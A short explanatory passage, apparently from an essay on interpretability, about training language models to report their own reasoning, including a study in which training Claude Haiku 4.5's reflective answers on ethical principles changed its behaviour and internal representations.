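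Researchers can train a model this way because they planted the concept themselves and so know the right answer. To train a model to describe how it adds, they would need a correct description of each calculation. Attribution graphs could supply some of these descriptions, but they work on a minority of prompts and need people to interpret them. If the graphs were wrong, the model would learn to repeat their mistakes.

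Gurnee and colleagues tried to change Claude Haiku 4.5's reasoning by training what it would say about that reasoning. They took tasks the model had partly finished, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it to reply with relevant ethical principles, but did not train the behaviour itself. Afterwards the model behaved better on such tasks even when nobody asked it to reflect, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Suppressing these representations largely reversed the improvement.

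Training a model's self-reports can therefore change the process they are supposed to describe. This change could make the reports more faithful by bringing the process closer to them, but the improved behaviour does not show that the model's reflections described its reasoning accurately.
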